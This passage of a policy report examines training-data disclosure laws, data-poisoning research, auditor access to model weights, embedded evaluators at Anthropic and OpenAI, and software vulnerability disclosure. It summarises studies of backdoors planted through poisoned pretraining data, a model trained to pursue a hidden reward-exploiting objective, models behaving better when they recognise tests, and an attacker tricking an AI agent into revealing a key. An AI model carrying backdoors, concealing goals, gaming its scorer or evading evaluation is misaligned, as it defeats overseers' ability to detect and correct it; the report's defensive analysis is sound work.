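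Even this much disclosure is in dispute. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, in an order that criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

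xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the case for the law, which is that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems, and that users need the information to make informed choices.

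Sokhansanj notes that xAI's trade-secret claim becomes much weaker if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's. The law is therefore easiest to defend in court if it requires very little disclosure, but then the public learns very little from it.

### Poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker who plants material to corrupt a model must control a fixed share of its training data. For a large model, that share would be an enormous amount of text.

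The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so they used more than 20 times as much clean text for the largest model as for the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of added documents, for a total of 72.

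The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's writing (roughly, how unpredictable each word is) with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or more poisoned documents, models of every size showed a rise of over 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

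Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) has since shown in models of up to 4 billion parameters that a more dangerous backdoor can survive such training, even if the attacker knows nothing about the developer's methods.

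Would documentation have helped the attacker in the 2025 study? Not in the experiment itself, because the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get them collected. Anthropic argued that this, rather than the number of documents, was already the main obstacle, and it is the one that documentation could lower. If an attacker needs *n* documents in the final data, and each planted page has a probability *p* of getting there, he has to plant about

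**n / p**

pages. To take invented figures, 250 documents would require 25,000 planted pages if *p* is 1%, but only 2,500 if better information raises *p* to 10%.

Attackers can do without that information. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who does not know which pages a developer collects. They estimated *p* at well under 1% for the method they studied, but still judged the attack feasible because the attacker could automate the work.

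The current summaries add little to that baseline. Anyone can look up which sites Common Crawl covers, so an attacker learns almost nothing from seeing it named. A full list of domains would help him somewhat more, since it would confirm which small, poorly moderated sites a developer had used and might use again. Details of the filters would probably help him even more. Filtering removed most of the planted pages in Graf and colleagues' simulation, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who know how a filter works can write material that passes it. Neither law requires a developer to describe its filters in that much detail.

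The domain list does little to help defenders against poisoning. Souly and colleagues think this kind of attack somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. But the developer already has the data and doesn't need the list to inspect it. Outsiders could help search only if they had the documents, not just a list of sites. The owners of listed sites might moderate more carefully, though they would have little reason to do so for OpenAI's benefit.

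Souly and colleagues published their result even though the study could encourage attackers, reasoning that developers needed to know about an attack they might have thought impossible. They did not publish their code or data.

### Private text and illegal images

Models memorise some of their training data, and attackers can sometimes get them to repeat it. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether the data includes personal information, but that is too general to guide such an attempt. The name of a private medical or legal archive would be more useful, because the attacker would know what sort of text to try to extract. The EU form largely avoids this risk by requiring developers to name private datasets only when those names are already public. Zingg and colleagues nonetheless call it naive to assume that unpublished data will stay hidden, since researchers have extracted training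 text from closed models by querying them. Removing private information before training protects people better than keeping the data sources secret.

Publishing a whole dataset carries a larger risk, as LAION-5B illustrates. LAION, a German non-profit, released this dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption, in 2022. Developers used it to train image generators including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them, mostly by matching the images against databases of known abuse material.

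Thiel could do this work because the dataset was open. No outsider could have run the same search on the private collections behind other image generators, which may have had the same problem. But anyone else could download the list too, and an offender could potentially have used it to find such images. Developers who had downloaded the images for training might also have possessed illegal material without knowing it.

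LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. Many of those links were probably dead by then. LAION urged users to switch to the new version but could not recall copies of the old one.

The case supports letting outsiders search training data, but the list did not have to be public for that. A child-protection organisation could have checked it against databases of known images before release and found much of the same material. LAION could then have published a cleaner list. However, this arrangement depends on somebody asking for the check, whereas Thiel could search the public list without permission.

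A dataset made of web addresses is also vulnerable because whoever controls an address can change its content. Zingg and colleagues note that attackers can use this to poison the data after the dataset is published. For such datasets, the exact list of addresses is much more useful to an attacker than the name of the collection.

### Data that developers leave out

Some developers leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. To judge this safeguard, a reader needs to know what the developer excluded, but an attacker can use the same information to decide what to put back.

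In 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They published the model's weights, code and training data. They excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They documented the exclusion and reported that the model did poorly on such viruses, as they had intended.

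Later in 2025, Black and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* by training the published model further on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen, but it did only slightly better than guessing on a test closer to practical misuse. The further training therefore partly reversed the effect of the exclusion, although it did not produce a model that could design a dangerous virus.

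The documentation probably contributed little to this. Anyone who tested Evo 2 on viruses would soon have noticed the gap, and public databases hold many of the missing genomes. The open weights and the available data contributed most. The documentation helped defenders more, because it let Black and colleagues test a specific claim and warn other developers not to rely on it too heavily.

Zingg and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering in general, calling it one of the few safeguards that stay robust after a developer releases the weights. The two findings may be compatible. Restoring an ability takes data as well as computing power, so filtering should remain effective for longer if the excluded material is scarce, scattered or hard to recognise. Virus genomes are none of these, because scientists have collected and labelled them for decades.

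That reasoning leads to proposals to control the data itself. In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed grading biological data by hazard, in five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most data would stay open. The highest levels would cover a narrow range of results, such as measurements that connect a virus's genes to how well it spreads. Approved researchers would work with this data in secure computing environments. The proposal mainly concerns new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already in public databases.

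Grading would slow some work on vaccines and disease surveillance, and a high grade would show adversaries which data was worth stealing, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Biology journals face similar choices when they decide whether to publish an experiment in full. But a shared scale could make documentation safer, because a developer could state that it had excluded everything above a certain grade without publishing an inventory of dangerous material. An auditor could then check that statement against the data.

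Neither current law deals well with the exclusion of hazardous biology from training data. The EU form covers the removal of illegal content, but most hazardous biology is legal. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned their data, so a developer might mention the exclusion there, but it could do so as briefly as it liked.

### What published data can prove

Documentation helps with three main tasks: enforcing copyright, detecting contaminated tests and auditing how a developer chose its data. The summaries are most useful for copyright. An illustrator who finds her website on a list of domains has a reason to question the developer, and the Commission recommends that developers also answer questions about unlisted domains. Answering is voluntary, and the AI Office will not check individual works. OpenAI describes only the kinds of site it used, which gives her no basis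 for asking about her own.

To detect a contaminated test, a researcher has to search the training text for the test's questions, so a summary is nearly useless and the researcher needs open data. Open data also allows a proper audit, such as checking whether a developer removed personal information as promised.

All of these uses depend on the published data being the data the developer trained on. Zingg and colleagues found that users have no practical way to confirm this for large models. Users can verify that a file has not changed since publication, look for suspicious patterns in the weights, and retrain parts of the model as a rough check, but none of these methods would rule out an additional, undisclosed dataset.

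The problem affects some claims much more than others. If a researcher finds test questions or pirated books in a published dataset, the developer can hardly claim that it published the wrong data, since it has little reason to invent evidence against itself. But if she finds none, she has learned little, because the developer may have left them out of the published version. Open data is therefore better for exposing faults in a model's training data than for proving that it has none. Even when researchers find a fault, they may not be able to tell who was responsible, since, as Zingg and colleagues point out, a backdoor in the data could be the work of the developer or of a stranger who poisoned a website.

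The risk of being sued gives developers a reason to publish less about their training data. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led to a decline in open training data, because anyone can search open data for copyrighted or private material, while plaintiffs find it harder to prove what a closed dataset contains. Some developers of otherwise transparent models publish most of their data and withhold the rest. Concern about liability probably influences training data documentation more than fear of data poisoning does.

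Exclusions of dangerous data are hard to verify. A published dataset cannot prove that a developer removed particular viruses from the training data, because the dataset may be incomplete even if it looks complete. Testing the model gives some evidence, as it did with Evo 2. An inspector with access to the developer's records of the training run could provide better evidence, and the list of removed material would not need to be public.

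## Access to weights and internals for auditors

Outside auditors can check claims that a developer cannot safely prove in public, such as that it removed information about certain viruses from a model's training data. To do this, they need access to the model and sometimes to the developer's records and staff. Each form of access also creates another way for secrets to leak.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

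Auditors with black-box access can send a model requests and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, but cannot see its internals. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). With white-box access, auditors can read all the activations, fine-tune the model, and use gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) takes these definitions from earlier work by Stephen Casper and others.

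| Access | What auditors can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Dangerous abilities and safeguard failures that some prompt brings out | Prompts that work |
| Grey-box | Answers the model nearly gave; small changes in ability that a few sample answers would miss | Details of the model's design |
| White-box | Abilities hidden by refusal training; inputs that cause rare failures; some backdoors | The weights, or a method for removing safeguards |

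Instead of the public product, a developer can give black-box testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, and switch off the filters around it. The results show roughly what a criminal could get after defeating every safeguard. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious evaluator could use the same version to plan a cyberattack. Black-box access can therefore be more dangerous than grey-box access to an ordinary model.

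Grey-box access can expose trade secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers spent under $20 to work out the internal width of two older OpenAI models from the probabilities that the company's public interface returned.

### The argument that black-box access is too little

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for deeper access. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they will probably miss failures nobody thinks to look for, whereas gradients can guide the search. When a product combines a model with filters, testers who see only the final answer may not know which part stopped a request, or what would happen if that part failed. A failure found from outside also reveals little about its cause, so the developer may fix that one example but leave the underlying problem.

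The paper also recommended "outside-the-box access", meaning documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Later experiments support both recommendations.

Che and colleagues (2025) tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models and were able to undo the leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The results of attacks that altered a model also helped predict how well it would resist new attacks made through prompts alone. An auditor who can alter a model can therefore get a cautious estimate of the danger from jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

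In another 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only black-box access failed. Four teams are too few to prove much. Searching the training data also greatly helped the successful teams, so the result supports outside-the-box access at least as strongly as access to the weights.

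Outsiders have usually tested the last saved version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and how much may depend on whether the company is monitoring it and how staff respond. Apollo was already trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

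Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. White-box access lets auditors alter the activations linked to that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. To learn whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, an auditor often needs only a helpful-only version of the model and enough time to test it. The case for access to internals is stronger when the concern is a backdoor, a hidden objective, or what a thief could do by fine-tuning the weights.

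### Publishing weights, handing over a copy, and working on the developer's machines

"Giving access to the weights" can mean publishing them, sending an auditor a copy, or letting the auditor run experiments on the developer's own computers. White-box auditing is possible under all three, but the risks are very different.

| Arrangement | Theft | Alteration | Irreversible spread |
|---|---|---|---|
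| Developer publishes the weights | Nobody needs to steal them | Anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing | Certain |
| Auditor receives a copy | Thieves can attack the auditor as well as the developer | The auditor or a thief can alter the copy without the developer knowing | Possible after one leak |
| Auditor works on the developer's machines | A thief has to get a very large file past the developer's controls | An auditor could tamper with the live model, unless the developer provides a separate test copy | Unlikely, although people remember what they have seen |

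Meta's LLaMA shows how the second arrangement can turn into the first. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories, and considered applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. It asked websites to remove copies, with little effect.

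Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training the smallest one to follow instructions. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and no one has documented catastrophic harm from the leak. A similar leak of a model like Mythos would be far more serious, and it could not be undone either.

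Small risks add up across holders of the weights, as they do across repeated jailbreak attempts. If each holder is 99% likely to keep the weights safe, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five holders but over 99% with 500. Meta's programme was for research in general, which needs many participants, while an audit needs only a few. A developer that sends a copy to one well-protected auditor therefore takes a much smaller risk than Meta did.

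The developer takes even less risk if the weights never leave its systems. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which auditors use grey-box and some white-box tools through an interface but cannot download the weights. The developer's ordinary defences then also cover the auditor's access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

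The main drawback is that the auditor depends on the developer's machines. The developer might watch the tests, supply a different version of the model, or end the work when it becomes awkward. An evaluator with private questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, may also be unwilling to load them onto a company's servers. Secure enclaves, sealed parts of a computer that even its owner cannot read, could in principle protect both sides' secrets. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to use before people can widely rely on them.

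### Levels of access

The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which it describes as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not explain what these terms mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe correspond to these terms.

| Level | Model access | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Term in the Code |
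|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

The paper treats the time auditors get as a separate question from their level of access. Evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditors with full access to a model's internals for five days may find less than auditors with black-box access and a month to design their own tests.

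Information about safeguards varies just as widely. At the low end, a developer gives evaluators a high-level list of its safeguards. At the high end, it discloses the thresholds at which its filters block a request, and even the weights of the filter classifiers. A list helps evaluators plan, while thresholds also let them work out how many attacks narrowly failed and how many more would succeed if the developer loosened the filter to inconvenience fewer customers.

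Classifier weights are the most dangerous item in this range. A criminal with a copy could use gradients to guide his search, test millions of phrasings on his own computer, and risk a ban only when he sent the one that worked. Auditors can do useful white-box work on a classifier without having a copy, so there seems to be little reason to let the weights leave the developer's machines.

Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak information and that developers can probably limit the risk with measures from other industries. These include temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, logs of every file opened, non-disclosure agreements, and on-site reading rooms. The measures should work well against carelessness and ordinary dishonesty. The paper gives less reason to think they would stop a foreign intelligence service,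 which a non-disclosure agreement would not deter.

Even honest evaluators can reveal one company's secrets to another. An evaluator who has seen how one laboratory trains its models may ask better questions at the next, and may reveal something about the first laboratory by asking them. Access also takes staff time, because employees who understand the systems have to set up accounts, supervise visitors and explain what the records mean.

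### Confidential evidence and public conclusions

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers should keep many safety details confidential, but think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. They compare the auditors they propose to financial auditors, who also see confidential records and publish conclusions.

The most sensitive material would go to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The paper suggests that an AI system could analyse or summarise information too sensitive to share even with them, and pass on only the result. Auditors would then have to trust that system and would need a way to check that the company had not chosen or instructed it to leave things out.

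The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much auditors must take on trust. At the lowest, AAL-1, they rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest, AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. A developer determined to mislead its auditors might therefore succeed, even if the auditors had excellent access by today's standards.

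These levels measure how much assurance an audit gives about a company, whereas Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 measure how much access auditors have to a model. An auditor could have full white-box access to one model and still give little assurance about a company that was using another without disclosing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its use of unreleased models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They also want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make an audit misleading within days.

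### What the law says about access

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the documents the Commission has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

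The article does not mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover white-box tests on the developer's machines. It is less clear whether the Commission could take a copy of the weights, and it would rarely need one. A government office holding the weights of several leading models would be an even more attractive target than one holding their Model Reports.

California law gives the state no comparable power to examine a model, but SB 53 removes one obstacle to voluntary testing. Under the act, giving a third party access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can let evaluators test the model before release without first publishing a transparency report. The exception probably would not cover a bank that received an early version mainly to find flaws in its own software, even if the bank also sent the developer some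 comments.

### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them but have a much smaller security budget than any one of them. METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year that show the danger. METR classes unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and models without safeguards as sensitive, and information about architectures, training, release dates and internal incidents as highly sensitive.

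In March 2026, attackers stole an API key (a password that lets software use a company's models) from a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material. The researcher had put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. Its login check failed without warning, and the attackers got one of the researcher's AI agents to reveal the key. Over three weeks, they used it for work that would have cost about $600,000, all on publicly available models. METR missed this partly because its own tests use so much computing, and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

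In May, hackers probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick its staff. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database wasn't supposed to contain sensitive material, but it held some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR. The hackers had also tried that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw.

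METR investigated both incidents with outside security consultants and concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either, but it still called them near-misses. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of keys. By publishing the account, METR gave other small evaluators a list of mistakes to check for.

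Evaluators can also lose control of the models they test. The three intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened because somebody left internet access open in an outside evaluator's test environment, where Claude models were running without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It now asks anyone testing such a model with reduced safeguards to isolate it, check the isolation before each test, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time.

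Anthropic is partly to blame, as it says its own monitoring had overlooked third-party evaluations "above all". A developer that removes a model's safeguards for a test should probably check the evaluator's setup as carefully as its own. But if the developer controls every detail of that setup, the evaluator becomes less independent.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wanted to be publicly accountable without publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive information. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on the company's equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

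This arrangement addresses several of the earlier worries. Evaluators can follow a model through training, talk to the people who built it, and compare what the company says with its records. They also have less reason to move sensitive files onto METR's systems. However, METR also assesses OpenAI, so a spy who recruited one well-placed METR employee might learn about both companies.

The strongest criticism has been about independence. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the announcement in response to Anthropic's earlier pledge, calls the comparison absurd, because examiners work for a government and have legal powers. Gyges makes five main objections:

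- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.
- It has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.
- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
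- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The March theft gives some idea of what free model use is worth, although METR did not name the developer that supplied the credits. Although METR cannot easily use the credits to pay salaries, it would struggle to do its research without them. The funding link is less direct, and Gyges admits being unable to prove that anyone intended the RAND money for METR. A small team of auditors doesn't have to watch everything if it can choose what to inspect, but six people will still miss a lot.

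Social ties are harder to dismiss, because readers cannot tell what an evaluator with closer or weaker ties would have written. Friends can still be honest critics. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which reflected poorly on Anthropic. People with the skills to audit a frontier laboratory often come from the same small field, so excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few candidates.

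Gyges considers Anthropic's power to end the arrangement the least important objection, but it may be the most important. Even an evaluator with independent funding and no friends at the company would have to leave if Anthropic asked. OpenAI's programme shows how much such arrangements depend on the company's goodwill.

### OpenAI's narrower version

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

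Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will see raw chains of thought and selected internal tests, but that this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI provides the devices and must approve each person Transluce sends. Screening for security risks is sensible, but OpenAI can also screen for conflicts of interest, which a third party could judge more credibly.

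Apollo was to have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot easily settle this dispute over the scope of an agreement that the two sides had announced less than three weeks earlier.

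In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance.

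Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies that would suit both companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

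Legislators would still have to decide which kinds of access to require. Transluce's agreement may give them useful evidence, because Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

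## Software vulnerability disclosure and flaws in AI models

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before telling everyone else. Software security researchers have argued about this for over thirty years. Most now favour coordinated disclosure, which means telling the product's maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline. This works best when the maker can fix the flaw in the time allowed. AI tools now find software flaws faster than some maintainers can fix them, and many flaws in AI models have no reliable fix.

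### From secrecy to deadlines

At first, someone who found a flaw could report it to the vendor (the company that made the product), which could ignore the report or threaten to sue. Hall and colleagues describe how, from the late 1980s, researchers also shared flaws through e-mail chains and online magazines. Some practised "full disclosure" on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, publishing all the details of a flaw at once, sometimes with working exploit code and before a patch existed. They thought publicity would make vendors act. Critics replied that it left users defenceless, and a 2001 Microsoft essay called for an end to "information anarchy".

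In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, announced a compromise on Bugtraq. It would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC (2000)). It would still not publish exploits, according to Government Technology.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, adopted disclosure deadlines after disappointing results from letting vendors choose the publication date. Over more than a decade of that approach, many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Another programme, the Zero Day Initiative, found in nine years of its own data that vendors patched faster under deadlines, and cut its limit from 180 days to 120. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* also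 reports Microsoft's objection that faster is not always better.

### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture lets an attacker take over a software library that several phone makers build into their products. She asks CERT/CC for help. The case would then go roughly as follows, based on the process that CERT/CC describes:

1. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
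2. It contacts the library's maker and sets a publication date, usually 45 days away.
3. The maker writes and tests a patch. CERT/CC privately warns the phone makers and, if possible, they get the patch early.
4. CERT/CC or the maker assigns the flaw its CVE identifier.
5. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows its draft notice to the maker and the researcher.
6. On the agreed day they publish their notices, which tell users how to get the patch or limit the damage.

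If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the phone makers, sends the maker a reminder, and publishes anyway. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The researcher can publish on her own at any time, so the process depends on her willingness to wait as well as the maker's effort.

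Project Zero gives vendors longer but makes fewer exceptions. The table applies the rules in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* to some possible outcomes.

| What happens after the report | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Vendor releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77, so that users have 30 days to install it |
| Vendor gets a grace period and releases a patch on day 100 | Day 120 |
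| No patch by day 90, and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw; patch on day 5 | Day 35 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw; no patch, and no grace period | Day 7 |

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline about a week after each report, without technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the phone makers in a case like this one often don't know a fix is coming, so they are slow to pass it on to users.

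These announcements let outsiders check how well the deadlines work. By 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for 2026 listed 57 closed reports, 54 of them closed within 90 days and the other three within 101. Six more had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of these concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the two oldest had been open for 231 days. Project Zero evidently applies its deadlines to Google as well, but they don't guarantee a fix.

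### The case for a deadline

A vendor has reason to fix a reported flaw quickly because others may also know about it. Project Zero's main argument is that attackers regularly find the same flaws independently. CERT/CC adds that researchers who see no responsible way to publish often go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of Project Zero's 2,131 reports under deadline. The team published the other 95 without a patch. It argues that this helped attackers little in the short term, because a real attack needs several flaws and a typical report covers only one. It adds that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another way in. Project Zero has granted only ten extensions beyond its normal rules. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which became public 216 days after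 they were reported.

### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

Disclosure seems to speed up patches. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They found that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of finishing each day, a rise to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, which suggests that the publisher's standing matters.

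Disclosure also attracts attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, which makes attacks easy to spot. They matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. In their simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per machine per day.

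Patches also gave attackers information, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a vulnerability was published without a patch, compared with 16 days when a patch was released at the same time.

Those estimates are fragile. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and in one of the paper's models, patched flaws drew more attacks than public, unpatched ones. Honeypots also count attempted attacks rather than successful ones, and a burst of attempts against patched machines may do no harm.

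Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched past download records for the same files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a "zero-day" attack, one that exploits an undisclosed flaw. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months.

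After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This rise is a weaker argument for secrecy than it appears, because most of the earlier attacks hit only a few chosen targets, who had almost no defence. Disclosure showed many more criminals what to try, but it also gave everyone else a way to protect themselves. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so it provides little evidence about disclosing flaws that researchers find first.

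Together, these results favour something between silence and immediate publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* supports this more directly, finding that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, treats the deadline as a way for a public body to influence how quickly a vendor patches a flaw. A deadline is therefore most useful when a vendor could patch faster but has little reason to.

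### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

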